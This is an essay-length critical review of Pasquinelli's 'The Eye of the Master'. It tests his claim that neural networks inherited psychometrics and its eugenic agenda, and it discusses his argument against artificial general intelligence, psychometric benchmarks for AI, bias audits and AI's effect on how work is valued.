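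One of Gigerenzer's examples is the detection of faint sounds. Psychologists used to assume that a person hears a tone if its effect on the nervous system exceeds a fixed threshold. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets proposed instead that the mind compares two hypotheses, noise alone and noise plus a tone, and decides between them using a criterion that depends on how bad a false alarm or a miss would be. Statisticians already used this procedure to choose between hypotheses. In 1967 Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people find the causes of events by an unconscious analysis of variance, Fisher's technique for judging whether the differences between groups are too large to be chance. By then, about 70% of experimental articles used that technique.

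Pasquinelli adds a machine to these two steps from tool to theory. He argues that in the perceptron a statistical technique "implicitly became a brain model", and that statistics then became the model for artificial intelligence too. In Gigerenzer's account of computers, however, the machine came before the theory. His later article *How to Explain Behavior?* lists computers alongside statistics among the tools that psychologists turned into theories.

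More seriously, Gigerenzer's figures are about significance tests and analysis of variance, the tools of experimental psychologists. Correlation and factor analysis belonged to a rival community, and his article describes how they met resistance or indifference as models of the mind. In the early 1940s Egon Brunswik suggested that the perceptual system works out its surroundings by unconsciously calculating correlations. His colleagues mostly rejected the idea, and one of them, Ernest Hilgard, wrote in 1955 that "Correlation is an instrument of the devil". Fritz Heider repeatedly suggested factor analysis as a model of how people reason about causes, but American experimental psychologists ignored him. Kelley, who credited Heider with inspiring his theory, used analysis of variance instead. Pasquinelli is therefore wrong to report Gigerenzer as saying that the statistical tools "of psychometrics"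 turned into theories of mind.

A weaker version of Pasquinelli's extension is still possible. Gigerenzer distinguishes between how one scientist gets an idea and how a profession comes to accept it. Brunswik turned his own correlations into a theory of perception, though few people followed him, and Rosenblatt could have done something similar. But Gigerenzer can show that Brunswik started to measure perception with correlations in the late 1930s and only afterwards described the organism as an intuitive statistician, while Pasquinelli has no such record for Rosenblatt.

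Gigerenzer's article also gives a reason for caution about arguing from shared mathematics. In 1927 Thurstone published a model of how people compare two stimuli that was mathematically equivalent to Tanner and Swets's later theory of perception. Neither he nor his followers read it as describing a mind that weighs errors and makes decisions, and the later theory entered psychology by an independent route. A personality test and a neural network can likewise share mathematics without one having led to the other.

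### The argument against artificial general intelligence

Near the end of chapter 9, Pasquinelli writes that machine learning's use of statistical tools is a "counterproof" of artificial general intelligence. The "master algorithm" that engineers dream of is "a statistical illusion projected by data", and it exists only as a form of social life. He does not set the argument out in steps, but it seems to go like this:

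1. General intelligence, as psychologists measured it, is a statistical artefact that they mistook for a real thing.
2. Machine learning automates the kind of statistics that produced this artefact.
3. Artificial general intelligence is therefore an artefact too, and nobody will build it.

The claim that *g* is an artefact is half right. The correlations don't show whether *g* is a single cause, though Thomson's model gives one good reason to doubt that it is. Even if *g* were a total of many abilities, it would not be an illusion. The claim that machine learning automates psychometrics is weaker still, because the perceptron and factor analysis work so differently.

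Even if both claims were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the argument uses "general intelligence" in two senses. Spearman's *g* describes differences between people. If every pupil in a school got full marks in every subject, there would be no differences to correlate and no *g* to calculate, though the pupils could do everything the school taught. People who talk about artificial general intelligence mean the range of tasks a machine can do. Someone can think *g* is a complete fiction and still expect a machine to translate, prove theorems and run a company.

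Thomson's model even makes a generally capable machine look easier to build. If human intelligence is a large collection of separate abilities, engineers can add abilities until few are missing, without having to discover something that all thinking has in common. Pasquinelli may well be right that there is no master algorithm, in the sense of one simple principle behind all intelligence, but a machine could be generally capable without one.

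The statistical origin of machine learning does not help the argument either. Gigerenzer, whom Pasquinelli relies on, says that a theory is not bad just because it began as a tool, and that knowing where an idea came from helps in criticising and refining it. The same should apply to machines. Showing that a method cannot do something requires examining the method itself, and its history is at most a hint about where to look.

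Pasquinelli supplies the other premise his argument needs. He holds that intelligence is a social process with no inner logic, and that a neural network only records social conventions, such as which shapes count as a letter A. If so, a network might never get beyond what the society that supplied its data already knows. Unlike the argument from *g*, this implies a prediction about what machines will achieve.

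### AI as average intelligence

Pasquinelli states the prediction more strongly in the later essay, where he writes that AI is "a mechanisation of the average intelligence of a given society" and that it works from the average values of huge digital archives. He describes the result as a statistical model of the average human being, without the extremes.

This misdescribes how language models work. Training on text teaches a model to predict the next word from the words before it, so its output depends on the context. After the opening lines of a proof, the most likely continuation is what a mathematician would write, even though most people, and most of the text in the archive, have nothing to do with mathematics. Developers also train models further on problems whose answers they can check, rewarding the right answer however unusual it is.

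A result from 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as an average, because it concerns a problem the average person could not state. On October 26 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, produced by AI, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. It settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

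The committee also complained, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit. Pasquinelli could fairly use this. Elsewhere in the same essay, he writes that AI is superhuman because it embodies culture "as a collective actor", and a proof that builds on other people's earlier mathematics fits that description well. But a collective can know and do far more than its average member, so this claim differs from the one about average intelligence, and is much better. It also sets no obvious limit on what AI can achieve, since human mathematicians build on earlier work too.

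The book's separate claim that deep learning had reached a computing limit has also held up badly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated from OpenAI's published data that the error of the company's base models in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). The text in this case was OpenAI's own code.

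### Psychometric tests for machines

The way researchers now grade AI systems gives Pasquinelli stronger evidence, though his book hardly discusses it. In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts human abilities into broad groups based on decades of factor analysis. (This is the same Carroll who replied to Gould.) They derived ten areas from the theory, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed. They adapted tests of human abilities for machines and gave each area a tenth of the total score.

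OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. An adult with that profile would be a neurological patient. The ten areas come from the way abilities vary among people, and they may not be the natural divisions of a machine's abilities. Gould's warning applies here, because a reader who sees only "57%" might think it measures the amount of a single substance. The total is not Spearman's *g*, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose the equal weights themselves and did not derive them from correlations among AI systems' scores. Their score is a sum of separate abilities, which is closer to Thomson's view.

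*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) comes closer to a *g* for machines. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, soon become too easy, so researchers replace them, and old and new models often have no test in common. The paper gives every model one number for its capability, and every benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(-s(C - D))), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s the sharpness. If s is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, 88% when it is two units higher, and 12% when it is two units lower. A computer finds the numbers that best fit all the known scores at once. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test through other models that took both tests.

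Psychometricians use nearly the same formula, under the name item response theory, to place pupils and exam questions on one scale. Carroll defended it against Gould as a way to make sense of people's tendency to pass tasks up to a certain difficulty and fail harder ones. Ho and colleagues replaced the pupils with AI models and the questions with whole benchmarks. They used the scale to estimate, among other things, that better algorithms were cutting the computation needed to reach a given capability to about a sixth each year.

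A single scale is useful for measuring progress, but it raises the old dispute about *g*. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and one number can summarise this pattern without explaining it. Larger training runs may improve everything at once, which would be a common cause of the kind Spearman imagined. Developers may also be adding many separate skills to each new model, as in Thomson's account. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from the scores alone, but they can test them more directly than Spearman could, by changing how they train a model and testing it again.

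Both papers, from 2025, use psychometric methods to grade existing AI systems. This supports Pasquinelli's view that psychometrics has shaped how people think about machine intelligence, but it is not evidence that Rosenblatt used those methods to build a system in the 1950s.

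## Eugenic origins, the ranking of workers, and the book's critics

Pasquinelli thinks AI ranks workers because its mathematics came from psychometrics, a field created to rank them. In chapter 9, he calls psychometrics a pseudoscience and writes that Galton founded it with the "racist and eugenicist agenda" of showing a correlation between intelligence and ethnicity. In the introduction, he quotes the American psychologist Lewis Terman, who in 1919 matched ranges of IQ to classes of labour. Near the end of the book, he claims that this way of measuring intelligence, along with its agenda of social and racial segregation, "still operates at the core of AI". He infers that bias is intrinsic to AI systems, so engineers cannot simply repair it.

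### Galton, Binet and Terman

Pasquinelli covers Galton's agenda in a single sentence in chapter 9, drawn from Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man*, which spends only a few pages on Galton. Galton's own books give a fuller picture. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he traced the relatives of English judges, statesmen, scientists and other eminent men to argue that talent runs in families. In one chapter he ranked races on his own scale of ability, putting Africans about two grades below the English and the ancient Athenians about two grades above. He relied on counts of famous men and on travellers' reports, not test scores. He first applied correlation to bodily measurements such as height and forearm length.

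Pasquinelli is right about Galton's racism and eugenics, but he misstates why Galton measured people. Galton mainly wanted to show that ability is hereditary, so that society could encourage gifted families to have more children. In 1884 he opened a laboratory in London that tested visitors' eyesight, hearing, strength and reaction time for threepence each. He believed that sharper senses gave people more information on which to base their judgements, which helps to explain why, twenty years later, Spearman was testing how well schoolchildren could tell tones apart.

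Historians of statistics have made a stronger case than Pasquinelli does for the influence of eugenics on the field. Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in 1972 that eugenics prompted Galton's statistical ideas, and Donald MacKenzie, in *Statistics in Britain, 1865–1930* (1981), argued that it affected the mathematics too. He cites a dispute over how to measure the association between categorical variables, such as vaccinated or unvaccinated and dead or alive. Pearson, a committed eugenicist, assumed that a continuous, normally distributed quantity lay behind each pair of categories. This let him compare the inheritance of height with that of mental traits, which teachers had recorded only in rough classes. Udny Yule, his former assistant, had no interest in eugenics and thought the assumption absurd in cases like smallpox, because death has no degrees. A social aim does seem to have influenced Pearson's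 formula, which factor analysts later used, but the perceptron does not contain it.

In the later essay, Pasquinelli adds, again relying on Gould, that psychometrics evolved from craniometry, the measurement of skulls. But Gould tells a different story about Binet, who measured schoolchildren's heads and found the differences between good and poor pupils too small to be useful, so he turned to mental tasks instead. Binet also refused to treat his scores as a measure of inborn intelligence. In 1909 he attacked people who thought a child's intelligence was fixed, and described exercises for improving attention and memory. Pasquinelli names Binet with Spearman and Thurstone as part of psychometrics' "controversial legacy" and does not mention that Binet wanted to find children who needed help.

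Terman is a much better example for Pasquinelli. He adapted Binet's scale for American use in 1916, believed that intelligence was mostly inherited, and hoped that testing would help to stop the "feeble-minded" from having children. In the passage Pasquinelli quotes, Terman assigned people with an IQ of 75 or below to unskilled labour and those from 75 to 85 to semiskilled labour, and thought 80 or 85 ample for some skilled jobs. On the modern scale, where the average is 100, only about 5% of people score below 75 and about 16% below 85, so he can hardly have been describing the whole working class. He was estimating the minimum score needed for each kind of work. The passage is still a plan for assigning people to jobs by test score, and it is the book's clearest evidence that psychologists wanted to do this. Pasquinelli does not show that employers followed the plan.

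### From the purpose of the tests to biased machines

Pasquinelli's argument linking Terman to present-day AI depends on three claims: psychologists built intelligence tests to rank people, the statistics of those tests entered neural networks, and a method retains its makers' purpose. If all three are true, neural networks also rank people.

Ranking was one purpose of the tests, but the statistics that might have reached Rosenblatt are not the ones Terman used for ranking. Terman needed only a person's IQ and a cut-off, which don't require factor analysis or a space of many dimensions. Even if Rosenblatt had taken the perceptron's geometry directly from Thurstone, he would not have been adopting Terman's procedure.

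The idea that a method keeps its makers' purpose is even weaker. Pasquinelli relies on it when he writes that the use of deep neural networks in facial recognition is "not surprising", given their roots in nineteenth-century biometrics. Hospitals use the same kind of network to look for tumours in X-rays, which would have been hard to predict from Galton's work. Ranking people doesn't require a neural network either, since a taxi app can rank drivers by their average star rating.

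Binet's scale is a counterexample. He designed it to get children extra teaching, and about ten years later Terman was promoting a version of it as an aid to eugenics. Opponents of testing have also used psychologists' statistics for their own ends. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required workers to pass a general intelligence test, among other things, to get its better jobs. The requirements kept out far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance. The usual way to show this is to calculate the correlation between test scores and performance, so correlation, which Galton invented, became part of the defence against unfair tests.

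Pasquinelli's own politics also conflict with the idea that the mathematics of neural networks carries a eugenic agenda. Levant (2023) explains in *Matteo Pasquinelli's The Eye of the Master* that Pasquinelli thinks writing ethical rules into AI is not enough, because the rules leave property, wages and ownership as they are. He looks instead to the workers' cooperatives that owned and ran their own machinery. But a cooperative could train a neural network with the same mathematics as Google's. If that mathematics carries a eugenic agenda, the cooperative's network will carry it too, so new owners could put the network to fair use only if the agenda is not in the mathematics.

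Pasquinelli was also more careful about bias in the book than in his later essay. In the book he wrote that people should not regard bias "only" as a technical flaw, and called it an intrinsic feature of automation "in a capitalist context". In the essay he drops "only" and says that bias is not a technical flaw.

Some of the bias in machine learning can be reduced without a new kind of mathematics. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's program was wrong about 35% of the darker-skinned women and less than 1% of the lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17%, and Microsoft's had fallen from 21% to under 2%. Microsoft had broadened its training data and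 improved its program. A more accurate program can still help the police watch people who have done nothing wrong, but that is a problem with what the police do, and better accuracy may make it worse.

Pasquinelli answers this in the essay. He writes that even a model that treated every class, gender and race fairly would go on separating mental from manual abilities, and would widen the gap between skilled and unskilled workers. This complaint is more interesting than the one about error rates, and it has nothing to do with Galton.

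### AI as a measure of workers and pupils

The better version of Pasquinelli's argument does not depend on machine learning's historical origins. It is that whenever a machine takes over a task, employers learn which parts of a job still need a person, and they revise what they will pay for the rest. He put this most briefly in *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*, his June 2024 reply to *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master* (2024), a review in *Critical Inquiry*. He wrote that any machine implicitly contains a measure of value and a "social hierarchy of skill". He derives this from the Babbage principle, so it should hold for a loom as much as for a language model.

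Suppose an agency pays a translator 200 euros for a document. Then a program produces a draft for almost nothing, and the translator needs two hours to correct it, at 30 euros an hour. The agency will soon think of the translator's part as worth 60 euros. Because of the program, the agency has graded the translator's skills and judged most of them no longer worth paying for, without any test of intelligence. This happens to workers now, regardless of what Rosenblatt learned as a student.

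The 60 euros is a price, but Pasquinelli tends to treat it as a judgment of the person. He writes in the essay that whatever AI can do is precisely what people no longer consider art or a mark of human distinction. But a machine can destroy the market for a skill without changing anyone's opinion of the people who have it. People still admire chess grandmasters, for example, even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s.

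The Brazilian reviewers Diego Moura Gonçalves and Antônio Olegário Ferreira Neto (2025), writing in the sociology journal *Tempo Social*, give an example that suits Pasquinelli's argument better than the perceptron does. Haulage companies fit lorries with systems that record how the driver drives and how much fuel the lorry uses. Cameras in the cab can detect drowsiness or distraction and sound an alarm. The sensors and vehicle-to-vehicle links in such driver-assistance systems are also helping engineers develop driverless vehicles. Here companies measure driving before anyone automates it, whereas Rosenblatt's questionnaire and perceptron had different subjects.

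Even so, AI may be a poor instrument for measuring people. In *The Labor Theory of AI*, an essay in the *New York Review of Books*, Tarnoff (2025) contrasts AI with the factory, which brought workers together where the owner could see what they were doing. Nobody can follow the calculations inside a large language model, not even the company that owns it. An employer who asks such a model to rank job applicants gets no reliable account of the reasons for the ranking. The employer may use the ranking anyway, and rejected applicants will find it hard to challenge.

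For schools, Pasquinelli's main example is PISA, an international survey in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tests samples of 15-year-olds. In 2023 the OECD compared ChatGPT's performance on PISA questions with that of pupils and found that it could already compete with them. Pasquinelli calls such comparisons a worrying and highly unethical precedent. He fears that schools will begin to divide pupils into those whose skills AI can replace and those whose skills it cannot. Drawing on the historian Simon Schaffer, he argues that AI does so well in exams because a written exam already resembles the Turing test, in which a judge who sees only written answers has to decide whether they come from a person or a machine. An examiner likewise doesn't know the candidates and judges only what is on the paper.

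The explanation is good, but the example does not show AI grading pupils. The OECD was using the exam to test ChatGPT. PISA compares school systems and gives no pupil a mark, so nobody moved up or down a class because of the result. Pasquinelli expects AI's success in written exams to push schools back towards assessing pupils face to face, which would reduce the role of standardised tests in education. Rob Lucas mentions a more direct case of AI grading in *Unlearning Machines* (New Left Review, February 2024), where he reports that British universities were trying out AI systems to mark students' work.

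In the essay, Pasquinelli cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is easier for computers than seeing and moving. Office work is therefore easier to automate than manual or care work, and he thinks AI will probably downgrade the middle class rather than the working class. This forecast is hard to reconcile with the book, although the book already points this way when it claims that the software of delivery and taxi platforms replaced managers before it replaced workers.

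Terman's ranking put mental work above manual work. If AI makes accountants cheap and leaves plumbers and nurses in demand, it undermines that ranking and may even reverse it. Yet Pasquinelli says that AI reinforces the old hierarchies of knowledge and skill. He could reply that a hierarchy can survive with different people in it. Gonçalves and Ferreira Neto suggest something similar when they write that automating management widens the gap between insecure platform jobs and a small group of well-paid developers. That hierarchy would be steep, and perhaps worse than the old one, but it would depend on who owns and builds the systems and would not continue Terman's project of giving the better jobs to people with higher scores.

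### What the reviewers made of it

Most reviewers who mention psychometrics accept Pasquinelli's account of it. The warmest endorsement is from Pietro Omodeo, a historian and philosopher of science and Pasquinelli's colleague at Ca' Foscari. In *The Social Dialectics of AI* (*Monthly Review*, November 2024), Omodeo describes Rosenblatt as a passionate researcher of techniques for measuring intelligence, although Rosenblatt's thesis was about personality. Omodeo argues that these techniques reduced the mind to a set of measurable skills, and calls this prejudice the "original sin" of AI. He concludes that bias is part of AI's structure, because machines learn to classify with society's existing categories of race, gender and class.

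The point about categories is sound, and it explains bias without appealing to the origins of the mathematics. If the people who label the training data share a prejudice, the network will learn it. In support, Omodeo quotes Pasquinelli's remark that people have judged machines intelligent by comparing their behaviour with social conventions. But that remark is about how people assess machines, and is not evidence that machines classify people unfairly.

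Lucas is more cautious. He accepts that some of the perceptron's methods came from statistics and psychometrics, with their links to eugenics, and finds "striking resonances" with present worries about racial bias. A resonance need not be a cause, so he avoids claiming that Galton's aims persist in the software, and his position is much easier to defend. The history gives people a reason to look carefully at any program that sorts people, but they still have to find out what the program does.

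Gonçalves and Ferreira Neto think the book's greatest merit may be the link it draws between automation and the measurement of work, and they take Rosenblatt's debt to psychometrics as further support for that link. Marziali's (2025) review in *Tecnoscienza*, *Matteo Pasquinelli, The Eye of the Master*, also repeats the psychometric claim without testing it. She connects it with managers' efforts to tame the workers' struggles of the 1960s and 1970s, which came too late to explain a machine of 1957. More usefully, she objects that Pasquinelli leaves out everyday practices, and wonders whether his theory would hold up against a history of how people used these technologies. Terman's table of IQs and jobs needs this kind of history because it records a psychologist's recommendations, which personnel offices may not have followed.

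Levant, Kohlbry and Tarnoff discuss the book's labour theory of automation but not psychometrics. Tarnoff would have liked more evidence for the theory. Nyrup, in *Eyeing up the master’s tools* (2024), places the book in the debate about the harms and injustices of AI. Ginevra Sanvitale, in *Technology and Culture* (2024), found that the book gave a new theory of automation "a stable conceptual foundation".

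Pasquinelli's reply to Kohlbry does not mention psychometrics either, but it contains a standard for judging chapter 9. He criticises scholars who notice that two things have the same form, such as money and abstract thought, and infer that one produced the other. He writes that reasoning by analogy is common at the start of a hypothesis, "though usually not in the construction of a thesis". He sides with the Marxist economist Henryk Grossmann, who insisted in the 1930s that anyone who claims labour shaped science must show how technology connected the two. By this standard, the likeness between a table of test answers and a grid of pixels was a good reason to look for evidence in Rosenblatt's papers.
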